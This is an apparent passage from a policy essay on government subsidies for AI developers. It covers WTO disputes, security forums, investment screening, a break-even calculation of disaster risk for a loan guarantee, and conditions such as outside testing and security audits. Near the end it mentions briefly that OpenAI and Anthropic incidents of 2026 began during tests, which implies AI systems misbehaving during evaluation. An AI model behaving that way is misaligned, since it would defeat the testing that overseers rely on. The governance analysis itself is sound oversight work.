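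This works best for aims that states share, such as cutting carbon emissions. A grant for publishing better ways to test AI models for dangerous abilities could qualify. A subsidy meant to keep one country ahead in AI fits much less well, because other countries lose if it succeeds. Many AI subsidies have both aims, and Hoekman and Nelson accept that outsiders can't observe a government's true objectives.

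They also list the effects abroad that a government might care about, including the effect on its relative power, which is a strategic externality. They don't offer a way to compare that effect with a loss of $200 million, and they note that non-economic goals, such as national defence, have "no obvious measure".

The hope is that subsidy officials will develop a shared way of analysing cases, as competition officials have. American competition policy began in the late 19th century, largely because people worried about the political power of big companies. Lawyers and economists gradually adopted shared methods for judging economic efficiency, and competition law became more technical and less political. This precedent is encouraging for cooperation but worrying for non-price harms, because concern about political power faded in the process. Subsidy officials could likewise agree on how to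 measure lost sales but stop asking about security.

### A forum for security claims

In *Geopolitical competition, globalisation and WTO reform*, Hoekman, Mavroidis and Nelson (2023) prefer discussion to litigation for measures that governments defend on security grounds. Their model is the "specific trade concern", a question that one WTO member raises in a committee about another member's measure. The government responsible explains the measure's purpose, and specialists from both sides discuss whether something less harmful to trade would work. Members can ask about measures that the government never notified the WTO of, so an entry in Global Trade Alert could be enough to start a discussion.

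The main evidence that this can work comes from the WTO committee on product regulations. By the end of 2022, governments had sent it roughly 250 notifications that mentioned national security. Other members had raised 42 concerns about them, and none had led to a WTO panel, according to Hoekman and colleagues. Litigation had a worse record, because no government that lost a security case had carried out the ruling.

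The comparison makes the committee look somewhat better than it should. Security was central to only 27 of the 42 concerns, and a government may stop asking questions because it has given up. The committee also deals with technical matters, such as security standards for network equipment, on which engineers can often agree. *Noneconomic Objectives, Global Value Chains and International Cooperation* (2023), by the same three authors, leaves open whether such discussion would succeed in less technical areas. A decision to guarantee a national AI champion's debt probably falls into one of those areas.

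A forum of this kind can also lose important members. Governments and steelmakers used a similar forum on steel from the end of 2016 to share data on production capacity and state support. After three years, China and Saudi Arabia declined to continue, and China said it had already made more than its fair share of the capacity cuts. A forum on AI subsidies would be of little use without China or the United States.

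If discussion fails, Hoekman and colleagues would let the affected states respond in proportion to the harm. The subsidising government could offer compensation if the talks showed that it was mainly pursuing industrial policy. Otherwise, a process like arbitration could help work out how much trade the measure had affected and guide the size of any retaliation. If the hypothetical guarantee cost a neighbouring country's developer $150 million a year in sales, the neighbour could impose restrictions of about the same value. But if the neighbour had also spent $1 billion on a rival model for fear of falling behind, a calculation based on trade would leave out that spending.

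The obvious objection is that states would call every subsidy a security measure. Many already do something close to this. CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, observes that governments justify subsidies on climate, security or supply grounds, and that this shields them from enforcement in practice. Other governments have similar subsidies and so don't want to complain. AICGS's *The WTO and National Security* (2022) urged the United States not to defend its electric-vehicle subsidies as essential to security. The United States later used that defence for a related rule on vehicle credits.

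The forum could make it less useful for governments to label a subsidy as a security measure, because the label wouldn't end the discussion or rule out a response. Other governments could ask whether the measure makes sense as security policy. If a government guarantees $10 billion of a developer's debt for security reasons but doesn't require the developer to protect its models from theft, its explanation is hard to believe. A government with a real security aim should be able to point to conditions that serve that aim.

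Hoekman and colleagues want reviewers to defer to governments about what threatens them, including threats that are not imminent, and would extend the idea of security to cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Almost any AI subsidy could pass review on those terms, so the scheme depends on other states being willing and able to retaliate. Hoekman and colleagues also suggest that the cost of a measure to the country imposing it can reveal why the country imposed it. This test works for export restrictions, which hurt the country's own exporters, but less well for subsidies, because the company that lobbied for the money receives it and taxpayers bear the cost.

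### How investment screening handles strategic harm

Governments already judge strategic harm without putting a price on it when they screen foreign investments. For example, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether certain foreign purchases threaten national security. Its scientists, economists, defence specialists and technology experts work alongside lawyers.

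Reviewers of foreign investment consider who the investor is, what the investment would let it do, and how serious the consequences could be. If a Gulf state's fund bought 5% of a developer, they might ask whether it would get a board seat, access to unreleased models, or a say in where the developer builds data centres. Depending on the answers, they can clear the deal, seek changes or recommend that the president block it. They don't have to decide whether the theft of a model would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

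A subsidy authority could use the same questions, but it would overlook possible benefits if it ignored prices altogether. CFIUS looks for security threats and doesn't weigh them against cheaper products or faster research. That may be reasonable when a company can find another investor, but it is less so when no one else would fund the work.

CFIUS also can't screen most subsidies itself, because it reviews foreign investments. It has no role, for example, when the American government guarantees an American developer's loan. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought it unlikely that the government would use CFIUS to oversee frontier AI directly, though it could help.

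Secrecy is the main drawback of this kind of review. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought wind farms near American military facilities. CFIUS found a security risk, and the president ordered the company to sell without letting it see or answer even the unclassified evidence. In July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls should have had that chance. The court didn't question the president's judgement about security, and the parties later settled.

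When a company can't see the evidence, it can't correct a mistake about who owns it or what its equipment does. Other investors learn little about what to avoid, and outsiders can't tell a real threat from protection for a domestic rival. The Ralls ruling suggests a workable compromise for subsidy reviews. Officials could keep intelligence secret but give the developer the unclassified evidence and time to reply. They could also publish a short summary, so competitors could challenge a weak security claim made in a subsidy's favour.

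A subsidy authority could refer safety questions to a national AI safety institute in much the same way. It should ask what the money would change, because asking whether the developer is safe in general would also cover work that may happen without the subsidy. A deadline would also help. Specialists who expect blame for an accident but no credit for a useful product have a reason to object to everything. The authority could limit this by asking them for a probability and making the decision itself.

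### A break-even test of the guarantee

In a break-even analysis, officials work out how likely a disaster would have to be to cancel a subsidy's expected gains. Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion guarantee would produce $3 billion of public benefits, such as better medical research. It costs the public $1.28 billion, and the distortion costs rivals and their customers $0.7 billion. That leaves

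$3 billion − $1.28 billion − $0.7 billion = $1.02 billion

Now suppose that faster development could lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The added probability that would cancel the gain is

$1.02 billion / $1 trillion ≈ 0.1%

The guarantee is therefore worth giving only if it raises the chance of the disaster by less than about one in a thousand. Each row below changes only one input.

| Change | Gain before counting the disaster | Added probability that cancels it |
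|---|---|---|
| None | $1.02 billion | 0.10% |
| Public benefits of $2.5 billion | $0.52 billion | 0.05% |
| Public benefits of $4 billion | $2.02 billion | 0.20% |
| Distortion of $1.4 billion | $0.32 billion | 0.03% |
| Market rate of 8% instead of 9% | $1.66 billion | 0.17% |
| Market rate of 11% instead of 9% | −$0.27 billion | None needed |
| Disaster costing $100 billion | $1.02 billion | 1.02% |
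| Disaster costing $10 trillion | $1.02 billion | 0.01% |

The size of the disaster matters most, because plausible estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The market interest rate matters too. At 11%, the guarantee costs the public so much that it fails even if there is no safety risk, so officials could refuse it on ordinary grounds.

Nobody can reliably tell an added risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey disagreed about the risk from AI racing by far more than 0.1 percentage points. The test is still useful because it makes officials state what they would have to believe. A minister who says the risk is "low" may mean 1%, which would be ten times too high for this guarantee.

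The figure is higher if the causal link is in doubt. If there is only a 34% chance that the subsidy affects safety at all, it would have to add about 0.3 percentage points to the probability of disaster in the cases where it does. The subsidy could also reduce the risk. In some of the race models, money for a clear leader makes a disaster less likely, and a fall of 0.1 percentage points would be worth another $1 billion. Officials should therefore settle the likely direction of the effect before they debate its exact size.

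Officials should count only the risk that the guarantee adds. A developer could object that a large enough disaster would rule out any subsidy, since at $100 trillion an added risk of one in 98,000 would be too much. It might add that its privately funded work carries the same danger and needs no such approval. But if the developer would build the same data centres on the same schedule without the guarantee, the added risk is zero. The added benefits are also zero, and taxpayers would pay $1.28 billion for nothing. A government can't claim the full $3 billion in benefits while assuming the risk would have existed anyway.

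Officials also have to decide whose losses count. If only a fifth of the $1 trillion in losses would fall on the country giving the guarantee, and its government ignored the rest, the government would accept an added risk of up to 0.51%, five times what it would accept if it counted everyone's losses.

### Whether the whole transfer is a cost

Subtracting the full $1.28 billion is disputable, because taxpayers lose that money but the developer's owners gain it. If the owners live in the same country and every resident's dollar counts equally, the payment is a transfer and cancels out. The remaining cost is the damage done by raising taxes, which comes to $0.32 billion at 25 cents for each dollar. The gain before counting the disaster then rises to $1.98 billion, and the guarantee could add almost 0.2% to the risk before it stopped being worthwhile.

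Reviewers have good reasons to count more than this. Some owners may live abroad. If they hold 40% of the shares, about $0.51 billion of the transfer leaves the country, and an added risk of about 0.15% is enough to cancel the gain. A government may also reasonably care more about taxpayers than about investors in a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Officials should check whether the $3 billion of benefits includes the developer's $1.28 billion gain. If it does, subtracting the full cost to taxpayers is correct, because the same money is then counted once as a benefit and once as a cost. If the $3 billion covers only benefits to other people, subtracting the full cost gives the owners' gain no weight. Officials should check the distortion figure in the same way, because when the subsidised developer takes a sale from a rival, part of the rival's loss is the developer's gain.

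### Attaching conditions

A government that is unsure about the risk can attach conditions to a subsidy instead of refusing it, as the United States did for chip factories under the CHIPS Act. Bullock and colleagues considered it reasonably likely that the American government would use funding conditions to oversee frontier AI. They were confident that the government could attach such conditions to federal contracts, but less sure about grants.

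Outside testing is the most direct condition. An independent laboratory could check whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. The laboratory would need access before release, enough time, and payment that didn't depend on a favourable result. Its findings would apply only to the version it tested. Testing would also have to start before the developer gave the model access to the internet or powerful tools. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 began during tests, so a condition that applied only at release would have come too late.

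Security standards are easier to verify. Auditors can check who has access to a model's parameters, hire people to try to steal them, and check whether the developer fixed any weaknesses found. An audit shows only how good security was at the time, so officials would need to repeat it. They would also need auditors who have clearance to see sensitive systems and no other business with the developer.

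Paying a subsidy in stages gives a government leverage over the developer until the last payment. The government could guarantee the $10 billion loan in five parts of $2 billion, each worth about $256 million to the developer when it borrows the money. A developer that failed its security audit after two parts would lose guarantees worth about $770 million on the remaining $6 billion. The government can check for itself whether it has paid, but it still relies on auditors to judge whether the developer has earned the next part.

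Repayment is a weaker protection against accidents. A court can order a developer to return a grant, but this doesn't recover a stolen model, and a developer facing claims after a disaster might have no money left. Repayment is especially awkward for guarantees, because lenders would charge more from the start if the government could cancel its promise after a breach. The government could instead keep the lenders protected and raise the developer's annual fee from 1% to 3% after a failed audit, which would cost the developer an extra $200 million a year. Officials would have to be careful with a developer in financial trouble, because the higher fee could cause a default that the government would have to cover.

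Developers can also turn down money if the conditions cost too much. Suppose the developer with the guaranteed loan releases one model a year. Outside tests cost it $50 million, and each week of delay costs it $20 million in profit. With a six-week test, the conditions would cost $170 million a year, so the developer would accept them to save $200 million. With a ten-week test, they would cost $250 million, and the developer would refuse.

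A refusal wouldn't be a failure if the developer then borrowed less and built more slowly, because the government would have avoided paying for extra risk. But the developer might find another government willing to help. If a second country offered a guarantee worth $100 million a year with no conditions, the developer would go there rather than accept even the six-week test, because staying would make it only $30 million better off. The first country could keep the developer only if its conditions cost the developer less than $100 million.

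Moving would be harder than this suggests, because a developer can't easily move a finished data centre and its researchers may not want to leave. More likely, it would build its next data centre abroad and keep its headquarters where it was. The home government could still regulate the company, though it would have less control over security at the foreign site. Officials can test a threat to leave by asking to see the other government's offer and checking whether the power and chips would be ready on time.

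Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on minimum conditions and accepting each other's tests. Hoekman and colleagues expect groups of like-minded states to cooperate where the whole WTO can't agree. For AI subsidies, a small group could cover much of the market if it included the countries with the most chips, electricity and capital. The group would achieve less if a country outside it could offer all three. Foreign developers should be able to qualify on the same terms, since a safety condition that only domestic companies could meet would give other governments good reason to suspect protectionism.
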